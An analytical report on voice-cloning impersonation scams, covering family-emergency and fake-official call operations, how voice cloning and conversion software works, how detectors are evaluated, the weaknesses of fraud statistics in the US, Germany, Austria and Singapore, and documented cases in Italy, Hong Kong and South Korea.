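# Voice-cloning impersonation scams across languages, and how well detection and safeguards work

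## How does a voice-cloning scam work?

A voice-cloning scam is a fraud, usually by phone or voice message, in which the scammer imitates someone the victim knows or trusts, using software that generates synthetic speech from recordings of that person's voice. Scammers can use voice cloning in two older frauds. In a family-emergency scam, the caller poses as a relative in sudden trouble, or as someone acting for that relative, and asks for money. In a fake-official scam, the caller poses as police, a minister, a court, a tax office or a bank. Scammers carried out both frauds for years using only human acting, and a cloned voice replaces only one part of what is often a fairly large operation.

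### A family-emergency call

One unusually well-documented impersonation scam seems to have involved no AI. A group led by Oscar Manuel Castanos Garcia rang elderly Americans from call centres in the Dominican Republic and pretended to be their grandchildren. *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, reports that investigators identified more than 400 victims, with an average age of 84, and over $5 million in losses, or roughly $12,500 per victim. Four men have pleaded guilty, and in June 2026 a judge sentenced a fifth, who ran his own call centre, to four years in prison.

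Scammers first choose whom to call. In a similar case, US prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over call centres around Montreal. The callers allegedly worked from spreadsheets listing people's ages and household incomes, and disguised their numbers to make the calls seem to come from inside the United States, according to Northern Public Radio's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* (2025). German police warn that fraudsters also search phone books for old-fashioned first names and short numbers, which suggest an elderly subscriber, as Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone* reported in August 2026.

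In the Dominican group, an employee called an "opener" spoke first, posing as a grandchild who had just been in an accident. Prosecutors from the same office allege in *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme* that managers hired English speakers and gave them a written script, and that staff kept a running scoreboard of what each person had brought in. The authorities do not believe that the group used AI to fake American accents or imitate relatives, according to The Maine Wire's *Feds Bust Dominican Republic Based Fraud Ring Targeting Grandparents in New England* (2025). If so, hundreds of people mistook a stranger's voice for a close relative's, presumably in large part because they were frightened, and also because voices sound thin over the phone.

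A "closer" then called, posing as the grandchild's attorney, and named a sum. This handover helps the scammer because the imitation of a familiar voice needs to last only a minute or two. After that, the victim is talking to a supposed lawyer they have never met, so any plausible adult voice will do.

Scammers ask for secrecy to keep the victim from calling the real grandchild or the parents, which would immediately expose the lie. The Dominican openers asked grandparents to keep quiet to spare the grandchild embarrassment. In the Montreal case, the callers allegedly said that a court "gag order" barred victims from telling their family. The pretext that someone in custody needs money for bail or legal fees makes the request urgent.

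Collecting the money took the most people and organisation. The Dominican callers usually told the victim to pack cash and hand it to a rideshare driver, who delivered it to a nearby "runner" without knowing what was in the parcel. Some drivers took victims to the bank to withdraw more. Runners deposited the money or carried it to New York and elsewhere, and launderers moved it to the Dominican Republic. Callers often rang the same victim again, sometimes two or three more times, with a new complication in the story. The Montreal group allegedly sent someone posing as a bail bondsman to the victim's door, and took more than $21 million according to the indictment.

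### A fake-official call

A fake-official scam relies on an institution's authority instead of a relative's distress. The Singapore Police Force, in *Police Advisory On Government Officials Impersonation Scams Involving Physical Collection Of Monies* (2025), counted at least 384 cases of one variant between June and the start of September 2025. Losses were at least S$20.2 million, an average of more than S$52,000 a case.

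The first caller in that variant claims to work for a bank, an insurer or a government agency and raises an ordinary problem, such as an unpaid premium or a suspicious transaction. When the victim denies any involvement, the caller transfers them to a second scammer, who poses as an officer of the police, the financial regulator or the Ministry of Law and accuses them of something much more serious, typically money laundering. The second scammer then tells the victim to help the "investigation" by withdrawing cash, buying gold bars, or giving up jewellery, watches or pre-signed cheques. An "inspector" or "undercover agent" collects these in person, or the victim leaves them at a quiet spot.

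Props matter more in calls from fake officials than in the family call. ScamAlert's *Beware of Government Officials Impersonation scams* (2024), an anonymous account of one such call, describes police hold music, a "colleague" on a radio, a switch to WhatsApp and a fake arrest warrant. Singapore's Immigration & Checkpoints Authority (ICA) has warned of callers who wear imitation uniforms on video. The same warning covers people who pose as a relative or friend in ICA detention, so the two scams can overlap. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) reports that some scammers send a fake non-disclosure agreement to keep the victim from telling others.

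The scammer rarely needs to break into an account. Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). That figure covers every type of scam, but it fits the fake-official pattern well.

Scammers used these tactics before they adopted AI. Between 2012 and 2016, a ring with call centres in India posed as US tax and immigration agents and threatened people with arrest or deportation. It took more than $300 million from at least 15,000 victims, according to the Associated Press' *US charging 61 people in call center scam based in India*. In Singapore, sixteen people lost money to fake police officers in the first seven months of 2021, and one of them lost S$1.7 million, according to The Star's *Victim loses S$1.7mil to scammers posing as S'pore police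 officers* (2021). By October 2022, scammers posing as bank staff were also transferring victims to fake police officers. One victim lost at least S$199,000 this way that month, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Impersonation Scams Involving Government Officials* (2022).

### Where AI can enter

Voice cloning most obviously helps the opener, the scammer who makes the first call posing as a relative. In a March 2023 alert, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described how a scammer takes a short clip of a relative's voice from something posted online, runs it through a cloning program, and calls sounding just like that relative. With a good clone, the scam no longer depends on the victim mistaking a stranger's voice for a grandchild's.

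It is hard to say how much a cloned voice adds, because victims have reported perfect likenesses in calls that may not have used one. In comments under the FTC's alert, two readers recalled calls that sounded just like their own grandson or granddaughter, and a third recalled a similar scam on relatives about five years earlier. Some of those callers may have used clones. The Dominican openers almost certainly did not, and victims believed them too. A victim's statement that "it sounded just like him" is therefore weak evidence of cloning.

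A cloned voice is even less useful in a fake-official call, because victims don't know what an inspector at the financial regulator sounds like. Cloning helps when the scammer poses as a particular person whose voice the victim has heard, such as a minister or a celebrity.

Scammers can also use a chatbot to write or translate the script, and software to sort a list of targets, though a simple spreadsheet with an age column already sorts them fairly well. In both American cases, people still collected and laundered the money. Of the thirteen people whom US prosecutors charged in the Dominican case, eight were runners or organised them, and a ninth laundered the proceeds. Even a perfect voice clone would not have replaced any of these nine. The charges don't show how many people did each job in the whole operation, however, because most of the ordinary callers are not among the thirteen.

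### How software copies a voice

Most current cloning systems have two main parts. A *speaker encoder* turns a recording of the target, called the reference sample, into a numerical description of the voice. A *generator* then produces new speech to fit that description. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces this design to encoders that researchers originally trained to tell whether two recordings come from the same speaker. To do this well, an encoder has to keep what is constant about a voice and discard the words.

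Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-VC*, use a version that is simple enough to write down. A neural network with earlier training on large amounts of speech cuts the reference sample into L short frames and computes a list of numbers, h, for each. A second, smaller component gives each frame a weight, α, according to how much that frame reveals about the speaker. The weights add up to one, and the description of the voice is the weighted sum:

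c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

The vector c, which researchers call a *speaker embedding*, has the same length however long the sample is. They compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the voices have little in common. In tests of their own system, Li and colleagues used a separate encoder to measure this similarity. The output scored 0.52 against the target's voice and only 0.17 against the actual speaker's. Three slower systems in the same test scored between 0.42 and 0.50 against the target.

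The generator uses the embedding as an extra input when it produces the sound, so engineers say its output is "conditioned" on the speaker. If the embedding changes but the words stay the same, a different person seems to speak. Earlier systems needed further training for every new voice, but an embedding lets the generator imitate a voice that wasn't in its training data. A few seconds of audio may be enough for a recognisable likeness, though a convincing one takes more. According to Sun and colleagues, embeddings capture rhythm, intonation and emotion poorly, and they are worse when the sample is noisy or very short.

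### Typed speech and converted speech

The words themselves can come from a keyboard or from a person's mouth, and for a phone scam this makes a large practical difference.

A text-to-speech system reads out typed text, in a cloned voice if it has an embedding to work from. That suits a voicemail or a recorded message. It also suits the opener's part, a few seconds of crying and a plea for help before the "lawyer" takes the phone. It suits an argument with a frightened grandmother much less, because somebody has to type each answer while she waits. (A chatbot can supply the answers instead, which turns the caller into an automated agent.)

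In voice conversion, a person speaks live, and the software extracts what they say and the rise and fall of their pitch, then rebuilds the sound with the target's embedding. Because a person is speaking, the caller can improvise, interrupt and sob on cue with natural timing. Notebookcheck even calls conversion the only usable design for a call in which the victim asks questions and cries.

Voice conversion changes the voice but not the words, so the caller must still speak the victim's language. Sun and colleagues point out that it does not reliably replace an accent either. The reference sample of the voice being copied, however, can be in another language. In *X-VC*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested English speech with Chinese reference samples, and the reverse, and the system still carried over much of the target's voice.

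Until recently, delay revealed that a caller was using voice conversion. A converter has to collect a piece of speech and then convert it, and both steps take time. In *MeanVC*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) timed three systems on a single core of an ordinary processor. The two older systems took about 2.0 and 2.4 seconds to deliver each piece. They also needed 7 and nearly 14 seconds of computing for every second of speech, so they would have fallen further behind as the caller talked. The third system, MeanVC, took 0.21 seconds: 160 milliseconds (ms) to collect the piece and about 52 ms to convert it.

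Most of the gain in speed came from running the network fewer times. The slower generators build sound in small steps, or start from random noise and remove it gradually, running the whole network at each step. Ma and colleagues trained theirs to predict the average direction of the whole path from noise to speech, so it can produce speech in one step.

Other groups have tried to shorten the delay. Many converters look ahead, which means they delay their output until they have received the audio that follows, partly to get a steady reading of pitch. Zheng and colleagues encode the target's voice once, before the conversation starts, but their system still needs to buffer 240 ms of audio, plus 58 ms of computing on a graphics card. Guo, Ning and colleagues (2025) report an end-to-end delay of 77 ms in *SynthVC*. Li and colleagues use no look-ahead and convert speech in 20 ms slices. Computing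 time is extra, but at the speed they measured on a server processor, it would add little more than 1 ms per slice.

These numbers come from different machines and do not all cover the same delays, so they can't be compared directly, but they do show the scale. An ordinary mobile connection already adds 100 to 200 ms, according to Notebookcheck. A converter that adds another 20 to 80 ms goes unnoticed. One that adds 200 or 300 ms might be noticeable, but a victim could easily blame a bad line.

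### Two kinds of detector, and how to count their errors

A voice detector is a program that estimates from the sound of speech whether it is human or synthetic. A scam-script detector uses only the caller's words to classify a conversation as a scam or not. The Dominican openers spoke in their own voices, so a voice detector would have had no synthetic speech to detect.

A voice detector outputs a score, for example from 0 for certainly real to 1 for certainly fake. Someone has to choose the threshold above which a voice is labeled fake, and any threshold allows two kinds of error. A *missed fake* is a synthetic voice that scores below the threshold and passes as real, and a *false alarm* is a genuine voice that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine voices.

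Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 100 real clips and 100 fake ones. At one threshold, it flags 7 of the real clips and misses 7 of the fakes. Because both error rates are 7%, that is the detector's *equal error rate*, or EER. Lower is better, and random guessing would score about 50%. At a stricter threshold, the same detector might flag only 2 real clips but miss 20 fakes. Its EER would still be 7%, because the EER is measured only at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

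This makes the EER useful for comparing detectors, because nobody has to agree on a threshold first. Sun and colleagues note that the earliest shared tests in the field made it the standard measure. It is less useful to a bank or a phone company, which has to choose one threshold. Half the clips in the example are fake, but nearly every voice on a real phone line is genuine. An operator would therefore probably choose a threshold that flags fewer calls, to limit false alarms, and would miss more than 7% of the clones.

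## How much fraud actually uses a cloned voice?

Nobody has a reliable estimate. Police in Germany and Singapore do not record whether a scammer cloned a voice. The most quoted American figure is the number of complaints that mention AI, which could mean a chatbot, a doctored video or a nonexistent trading program.

### The FBI's count

The American figure comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's website for reporting online crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 "AI Related" complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. IC3 received just over a million complaints that year, with losses of $20.9 billion, so AI-related cases made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

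The label has a loose definition: the information in the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the definition does not require anyone to establish that the scammer used AI. Dividing the FBI's AI figures by its figures for all complaints gives very different shares for different crimes:

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints mentioning AI | Share | All losses | AI-related losses | Share |
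|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $929m | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | $2,135m | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $798m | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $3,047m | $30.3m | 1.0% |
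| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses. These scammers use AI to hold thousands of slightly different chats at once and to make videos in which a celebrity or chief executive seems to recommend a scheme. Some of the videos have cloned voices, so a broad definition of voice-cloning fraud would include part of the $632 million, but the FBI does not estimate how much. A complaint about a worthless "AI trading bot" would also fit the "AI-related" label, even if the scammer had used no AI.

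The FBI takes the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion lost to all investment fraud as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but there would also be a large gap if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

Family-emergency and fake-official calls mostly belong in two other rows of the table. IC3 files grandparent scams under confidence and romance fraud, and fake officials under government impersonation, though calls from someone posing as bank staff might be filed elsewhere. AI-related losses in these two rows total $26 million, which is 3% of the $893 million and about one dollar in 800 of all reported losses. Even this sum includes losses to romance scammers who only used a chatbot to write their messages.

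The FBI also puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a loved one seems to be in trouble, at just over $5 million. It is unclear whether this counts only cases involving AI. The figure follows a description of voice cloning, but it lacks the qualifier "with a likely AI-nexus" that the FBI attached to romance losses a few lines earlier. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributed the whole sum to cloned voices. If the figure covers all distress scams, the share involving AI is smaller and unknown.

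On either reading, $5 million is surprisingly little, since the Dominican call centres alone took about that much from some 400 grandparents. The figure may be low partly because a grandparent who hands cash to a courier after a landline call has no particular reason to report an internet crime. AARP's *New FBI Report* notes that the FTC collects reports on consumer scams more broadly. The FTC's 2025 total was $15.9 billion, from about 3 million reports.

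The FBI's breakdown by type is also incomplete. Each complaint should have exactly one crime type, but the rows of the full AI table add up to only 13,496 complaints (about 60% of the stated total) and $799 million in losses. The rows for all complaints also fall about 24% short of their total, so IC3 probably leaves many complaints without a listed type. The shares for single crimes are therefore approximate. The figures also can't show whether AI-related fraud is growing, because IC3 did not label complaints as AI-related in 2023 or 2024.

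People aged 60 and over are the usual targets of family-emergency calls, but they mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, less often than complainants as a whole. Scammers may use AI on older people less, or older people may be less likely to notice it.

### Why complaints can mislead in both directions

Victims mention a cloned voice only if they suspect one, and most cannot check. Unless someone records the call, the evidence is lost when the call ends. In July 2026, an 80-year-old woman on Germany's Baltic coast at first mistook a caller for her daughter, and according to Notebookcheck, nobody checked whether the voice was cloned.

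Other victims will blame AI when the scammers didn't use it, or used it for something other than cloning. *Fake calls in the name of Europol or Interpol* (tuenews, 2026) reports a warning from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office about calls that open with a computer voice. The voice says, for example, that someone has stolen the victim's passport details and linked them to a crime, and asks the victim to press 1. A person then takes over. A victim could truthfully tell the police that an artificial voice had called, even though the scammers had cloned nobody's voice and might have used an ordinary recording.

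Many victims also never report the crime. The Austrian Interior Ministry believes shame keeps many victims of shock calls from going to the police. Singapore's Minister for Home Affairs told parliament that the ministry had no estimate of how many scams go unreported (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Measures to Address Underreporting of Scam Cases*, 2025).

A little algebra shows how much these errors matter. Suppose that a share p of impersonation calls use a clone. Victims of a clone mention AI with probability s, and victims of an ordinary human caller mention it wrongly with probability f. If both groups are equally likely to complain, the share of complaints that mention AI is

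q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the FBI's figures for government impersonation, the share of complaints that blame AI (q) is 0.8%. If one in twenty clone victims suspects AI (s = 5%) and nobody suspects it wrongly (f = 0), then 16% of the calls used a clone. If half of clone victims suspect it, the share is 1.6%. If 0.8% of people who spoke to an ordinary human caller wrongly blame AI, q would be 0.8% even if no calls used a clone. Nobody has measured s or f for real victims, so we can't tell from the FBI's count which of these estimates is closest.

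### What Germany, Austria and Singapore record

German police distinguish several kinds of impersonation call. In the *Enkeltrick*, or grandparent trick, a caller poses as a grandchild who needs money. In a *Schockanruf*, or shock call, the caller claims there has been a fatal accident or an arrest, often with a fake police officer or lawyer on the line. *Schockanrufe, falsche Polizisten* (Knauth, 2026) reports federal police figures that combine these two. Cases fell from 6,658 in 2024 to 4,798 in 2025, but losses rose from €46.4 million to €49.0 million, so the average loss per case rose from about €7,000 to €10,200. In a separate category for fake police officers, cases rose from 3,946 to 4,646 and losses from €30.1 million to €49.5 million.

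This pattern could come from voice cloning, with fewer but more convincing calls, or from scammers choosing richer targets. The categories also overlap, since many shock calls feature a fake police officer, so some of the change may come from how officers file cases.

The number of reported scam calls can change sharply for reasons unrelated to AI. *Trickbetrug durch Enkeltrick und Schockanrufe in Hamburg 2024* (Hamburgische Bürgerschaft, 2025), the government's reply to a question in the city's parliament, lists 510 shock calls in 2024, down from 1,546 in 2023. Voice cloning was getting cheaper and better over the same period. Only 29 of the 510 calls succeeded, and they cost victims about €860,000. Police mainly credited the fall to joint operations with neighbouring countries, which had closed call centres in Germany and Poland. Online phone directories had also restricted their search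 functions in 2023, which made it harder to search by first name and town. The police had not checked the quality of these data, but sloppy records are unlikely to explain a fall of two thirds.

The Hamburg government gave no number when asked whether scammers were using AI to imitate voices, and referred to an earlier reply. The interior ministry of Thuringia, another German state, explained in August 2026 why such numbers don't exist. AI-assisted fraud is recorded simply as "fraud" in German crime statistics, and there is no nationally agreed code to mark it, according to the Thüringer Landtag's *Quishing und KI-basierte Betrugsfälle in Thüringen* (2026). Someone would have to read all 19,611 of the state's fraud cases from 2025 by hand to find the ones involving AI. Even then the results would not be comparable, because each officer decides without set criteria whether a case involved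 AI.

The same ministry had no confirmed findings about shock calls with AI-imitated voices. That is weak evidence that such calls are rare, since the only detection tool the ministry named works on images. The Federal Criminal Police Office says that people without deep technical knowledge can now imitate a grandchild's voice convincingly but, as Notebookcheck points out, that doesn't show how often scammers do it.

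The Austrian Interior Ministry's magazine reported about 700 shock calls in 2025, with losses of around €10 million, or roughly €14,000 per call. About 200 more calls followed by March 2026, with losses of €3 million. The article doesn't mention AI, although its opening example includes a familiar voice in the background of the call. In February 2026, investigators broke up a group in Vienna and the Czech Republic that had caused €4.8 million in damage. That equals nearly half of Austria's losses for 2025, though the group may have taken the money over more than a year. In a small country, arresting one gang can therefore change the statistics more than new software does.

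In Singapore, scam cases of all kinds fell by 27.6% in 2025, to 37,308, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. But scams in which the caller poses as a government official more than doubled, from 1,504 to 3,363 cases, and losses from them rose from S$151.3 million to S$242.9 million, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). They made up 9% of all scam cases but 27% of losses. The average loss was S$72,229, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Infographic for ASCB 2025*. That was down from about S$100,000 in 2024, whereas the average loss in Germany rose.

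Voice cloning probably does not explain Singapore's increase, since a cloned voice adds little to most fake-official calls, but the government has no count to test this. In the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question* of April 2024, a minister said that police did not track voice-cloning scams, though some complainants had alleged them. Mothership (2024) quoted the same reply, which described the number of such complaints in 2023 as "not high".

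More than two years later, police were still not tracking AI-generated impersonation. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026) explains that this is because police typically need a more detailed forensic examination to identify AI-generated material. Not tracking it is a sensible choice for investigators, since the victim has lost the same money whether or not the voice was synthetic, and following the payment is probably a better use of their time.

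### Surveys and forecasts

Companies and campaign groups have filled the gap with larger numbers. Perhaps the best known is McAfee's claim that one in four adults has experienced an AI voice scam, which comes from its 2023 survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries. McAfee sells security software, so it has an interest in public worry about such scams. The figure combines the 10% who said a scammer had targeted them with the 15% who said it had happened to someone they knew.

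The 15% is almost useless as a measure of how common the scam is. Even if only 0.16% of people had received such a call, about 15% of respondents would know somebody who had, assuming each respondent would hear about a call to any of 100 friends and relatives.

The 10% figure is more direct, but it depends on people recognising a clone. It is also very high. A tenth of American adults would be about 26 million people, while the FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI in any way. Some gap is expected, since most people don't report a call that cost them nothing, but a factor of more than a thousand suggests that many respondents were counting more than cloned voices. Outsiders can't check this because, according to Notebookcheck, McAfee never published the study's methodology. A bigger sample would not have helped if respondents can't tell a clone from a human.

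Some fraud figures are also wrongly attributed to official agencies as people repeat them. Notebookcheck traced a claim that AI fraud costs Germans €10.6 billion to a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey of 2,000 consumers, which asked about all types of fraud. Later versions attributed the figure to the Federal Criminal Police Office and Europol, but neither had given it. Another popular claim is that Germany's telecoms regulator recorded half a million fraudulent calls in January 2026, but that number is a caller-ID app's count of reports from its users.

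In 2024, Deloitte's Center for Financial Services, the research arm of a consultancy that advises banks, forecast that AI fraud would reach $40 billion by 2027. The forecast covers all fraud that generative AI might enable in the United States, not just voice cloning. Deloitte started from losses of $12.3 billion in 2023 and assumed growth of about 32% a year.

That starting point is close to the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime in 2023, by the FBI's count. Two years of 32% growth would bring it to $21.4 billion in 2025, close to the FBI's total of $20.9 billion for that year. Deloitte's forecast has so far been nearly right for all internet crime, but it was about 24 times higher than the losses in complaints that mention AI. The true amount of AI fraud is somewhere in between, and no one knows where, but people who quote the $40 billion as the coming cost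 of deepfakes are in effect counting every internet crime as an AI crime.

### What a sound estimate would need

Measuring how much fraud uses a cloned voice requires recordings, because nobody can test a voice from a victim's memory of it. The recordings also have to come from a random sample of scam calls. If police test only the calls in which a victim suspected a clone, the share of clones they find will be too high, and they will miss clones that were too convincing to raise suspicion.

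A few hundred recordings would be enough for a useful estimate. If a laboratory with a perfect test found no clones in 300 randomly chosen recordings of scam calls, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such calls use one. Measuring a true share of 5% to within two percentage points would take around 460 recordings.

Real tests make mistakes, however, and when clones are rare the false alarms swamp them. Take a voice detector that catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of human voices. If 2% of calls use a clone, it will flag 6.8% of all calls, more than three times the true share. The formula for victims' complaints also corrects this error, with s now the share of clones that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate:

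p = (6.8% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 2%

A detector's s and f can be measured, unlike those of victims' guesses, by running it on recordings already known to be real or cloned. Those recordings must resemble the scam calls in language, phone line and background noise. If the false-alarm rate on real calls were 6% instead of the assumed 5%, the same calculation would give 3.1% instead of 2%. Human examiners should therefore check the flagged calls, ideally against genuine recordings of the imitated relative.

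Getting a fair sample of scam calls is probably harder than testing it for cloned voices. Police mostly hear from people who lost money, so their files overrepresent successful scams. Researchers could record calls to decoy phone numbers, but they would miss scams that clone a relative's voice, because decoy numbers don't belong to people with real relatives. A better source would be a large panel of ordinary households that agree to have calls from unknown numbers recorded. The panel would have to be very large to catch enough scams, and recording would raise privacy problems because most of the calls would be innocent.

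Police could gather useful evidence more easily by searching the computers in call centres they raid for cloning software and reference voice samples. They could then publish how many centres had them and how many did not. Raided centres are not a random sample either, because careless groups are easier to catch. But one centre makes thousands of calls, and a search does not depend on what a frightened person thought they heard.

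## What do documented cases outside English show?

Published cases can show how scammers use synthetic voices and what evidence there is that a voice was synthetic, but not how common voice cloning is, because police and reporters pick out the striking cases. The best evidence is an expert's forensic analysis of a recording of the call. Official statements are weaker, since police, prosecutors, regulators and ministers usually say a voice was AI-made without explaining how they know. The victim's impression that the caller sounded like the real person is weaker still. Most of the prominent cases outside English rest on official statements. An expert did examine calls to two mothers in South Korea, but the broadcaster that hired the expert did not explain the method.

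### A minister's voice in Italy

In early February 2025, several of Italy's richest businesspeople received calls from people who said they worked for the defence ministry. The calls seemed to come from government offices in Rome. According to Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025), the callers then passed the phone to a man they introduced as Guido Crosetto, the defence minister. He asked for money to free Italian journalists held hostage in the Middle East and said the government could not be seen to be behind the payment. There were no such hostages, but the story was well timed. As D'Alessandro points out in *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme*, Italy had just secured the release of a journalist, Cecilia Sala, from a prison in Tehran.

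The callers asked for about €1 million. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost that much in two transfers because he believed the Bank of Italy would repay him. The gang allegedly asked him for another million, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history*. L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto* reports that the calls continued for days after he filed a complaint.

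Another target, the Beretta family of firearms makers, immediately suspected a scam. When someone posing as Crosetto's secretary rang one of his friends to ask for a mobile number, the friend called Crosetto to ask why. Crosetto then heard from a businessman he did not know, who had already wired a large sum to an account supplied by a fake "General Giovanni Montalbano". Crosetto alerted the authorities and published the story on X so that nobody else would pay.

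On 12 February, officials announced that they had traced nearly €1 million to a Dutch bank account and frozen it. Milan prosecutors were already investigating two Dutch men, aged 50 and 60, who held accounts in the Netherlands. Investigators thought the pair might be working for whoever had planned the fraud. Of the four complainants at that point, only Moratti had paid, though investigators suspected other victims, according to ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case*. In September, il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reported that prosecutors had returned almost all of Moratti's money to him. The article does not mention a trial or a conviction.

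The evidence that the voice was synthetic is an official statement from Crosetto himself, who said that the scammers had used AI to simulate him. The Carabinieri, who ran the investigation, questioned everyone who had spoken to the fake minister, the fake general or their supposed staff, according to Espansione TV's *truffa del falso crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025). Witnesses' descriptions of a voice can't establish how somebody produced it. D'Alessandro wrote at the time that it was unclear whether the targets had heard a recording or a live speaker using voice conversion. Reuters' account of a man who asked for money and gave reasons for secrecy fits a live speaker better. It would also fit a good human impressionist, since Italians who watch the news know roughly how the defence minister sounds.

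il Giornale's own article leaves some doubt too. It describes a cloned voice as the "leap in quality" that set a 2026 bank fraud apart from earlier cases, and it counts Moratti's among the earlier cases. That would be an odd thing to write if everyone agreed that Moratti had heard a clone.

Scammers have tried a similar approach without using a voice. Secolo d'Italia's *La denuncia di Palazzo Chigi* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Italian prime minister's office warned of fake WhatsApp accounts that used the name of Alfredo Mantovano, a senior official there, to ask entrepreneurs for money.

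### Bankers who knew the voice

The 2026 fraud that il Giornale referred to cost far more. Fideuram is a private bank that manages about €450 billion and belongs to the Italian banking group Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026, its chairman received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. The message asked for urgent transfers to complete a deal abroad and said the money had to pass through Fideuram's treasury for technical reasons.

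Someone who sounded like a prominent corporate lawyer then called the chairman, who knew the lawyer and recognised the voice. Emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm followed with details of the foreign accounts. On the chairman's instructions, the finance director sent about €95 million, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

The scammers used three channels that seemed to confirm one another, only one of which was voice, and did not break into any computer system. They imitated the lawyer on the phone but impersonated the chief executive of the chairman's group only by text. The chairman presumably spoke to the chief executive more often than to the lawyer, and would have been more likely to notice something wrong in a conversation.

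Fideuram's internal controls eventually raised the alarm. A bank in China blocked and returned more than €40 million, and a judge froze another €13 million in Portugal. At least €36 million is still missing, and the scammers have converted it into cryptocurrency. The bank and the prosecutors have recovered or frozen about 60% of the money, much less than the share Moratti got back.

Milan prosecutors are investigating two more cases of this kind, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). In May 2026, a manager at another bank allegedly authorised payments of about €24 million. The money moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain before investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona. A smaller bank lost around €2 million, some of which turned up in Croatia. Prosecutors have suspects in each case but have not linked the three.

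For all three banks, the evidence of cloning is an official account reported by newspapers. The Fideuram case is somewhat stronger because the chairman knew the real lawyer, who had nothing to do with the call. But neither article explains how investigators established that software had produced the voice.

A 2024 case in Hong Kong also used video. A finance worker at Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that everyone else on the call was fake and that the worker had at first suspected phishing. Seeing and hearing familiar colleagues overcame that suspicion. The evidence is again an official statement, from the Hong Kong police.

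### Crying children in South Korea

In February 2026, South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) issued an alert about "voice phishing", the usual Korean name for phone fraud, in which callers claim to have kidnapped a child and use a few seconds of synthetic speech. *Sob sob, Mom, a drunk person hit me* (Bae, 2026) describes the alert and prints transcripts of two calls.

The callers target parents in neighbourhoods with many private after-school academies, and already know the names of the child and the academy. The caller plays a short clip of a child crying and saying that a drunk man has hit them. He then says that the child swore at him in the street and is now in his car. South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) issued its warning shortly after hackers attacked Kyowon Group, amid fears that parents would be targeted more often.

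The scammers ask for only around 500,000 won ($375), supposedly to pay for the man's drinks or a broken phone screen. Voice phishers used to ask for much more. The FSS thinks they now choose an amount a parent can send immediately, without breaking into savings or taking out a loan, so that the crime is over quickly.

A scammer can prepare a short cry in advance with ordinary text-to-speech, which avoids most of the technical problems of live voice cloning. In one of Bae's two transcripts, the "child" speaks a second time and seems to answer the mother's question about where he is. But the reply, that he is in a car, is vague enough that the scammer could have recorded it beforehand.

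The FSS says that the cries are AI-made but has published no proof. *I'll Mutilate Your Child* (Lee and Kim, 2026), a report by the broadcaster SBS, describes calls to two pseudonymous mothers. One lives in Seoul and has a son in middle school. The other sent money three times after the caller threatened to mutilate her child. She said that the caller knew her son's name, age, school and local area, but that the crying convinced her most because it sounded exactly like him. An expert who examined the voices for SBS concluded that AI had generated both.

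This forensic analysis is better evidence than any made public in the Italian cases. It is still hard to weigh because SBS doesn't name the expert, describe the method or give an error rate. A few seconds of sobbing over a phone line must also be hard to judge.

Even if the expert is right that the voices were synthetic, they may not have been copies of these two boys' voices. The FSS points out that crying is indistinct and varies little from person to person, so a frightened parent can't easily tell whether a cry is their own child's. A scammer could therefore generate one recording of a boy sobbing and play it to every mother with a son of about that age. This would be easier than cloning, because the scammer would not need a voice sample from a schoolboy picked out by neighbourhood. Investigators could test this by comparing recordings from different victims. If the same cry turned up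 in several unrelated calls, it could not be a clone of each family's child. Lee and Kim do not mention such a comparison.

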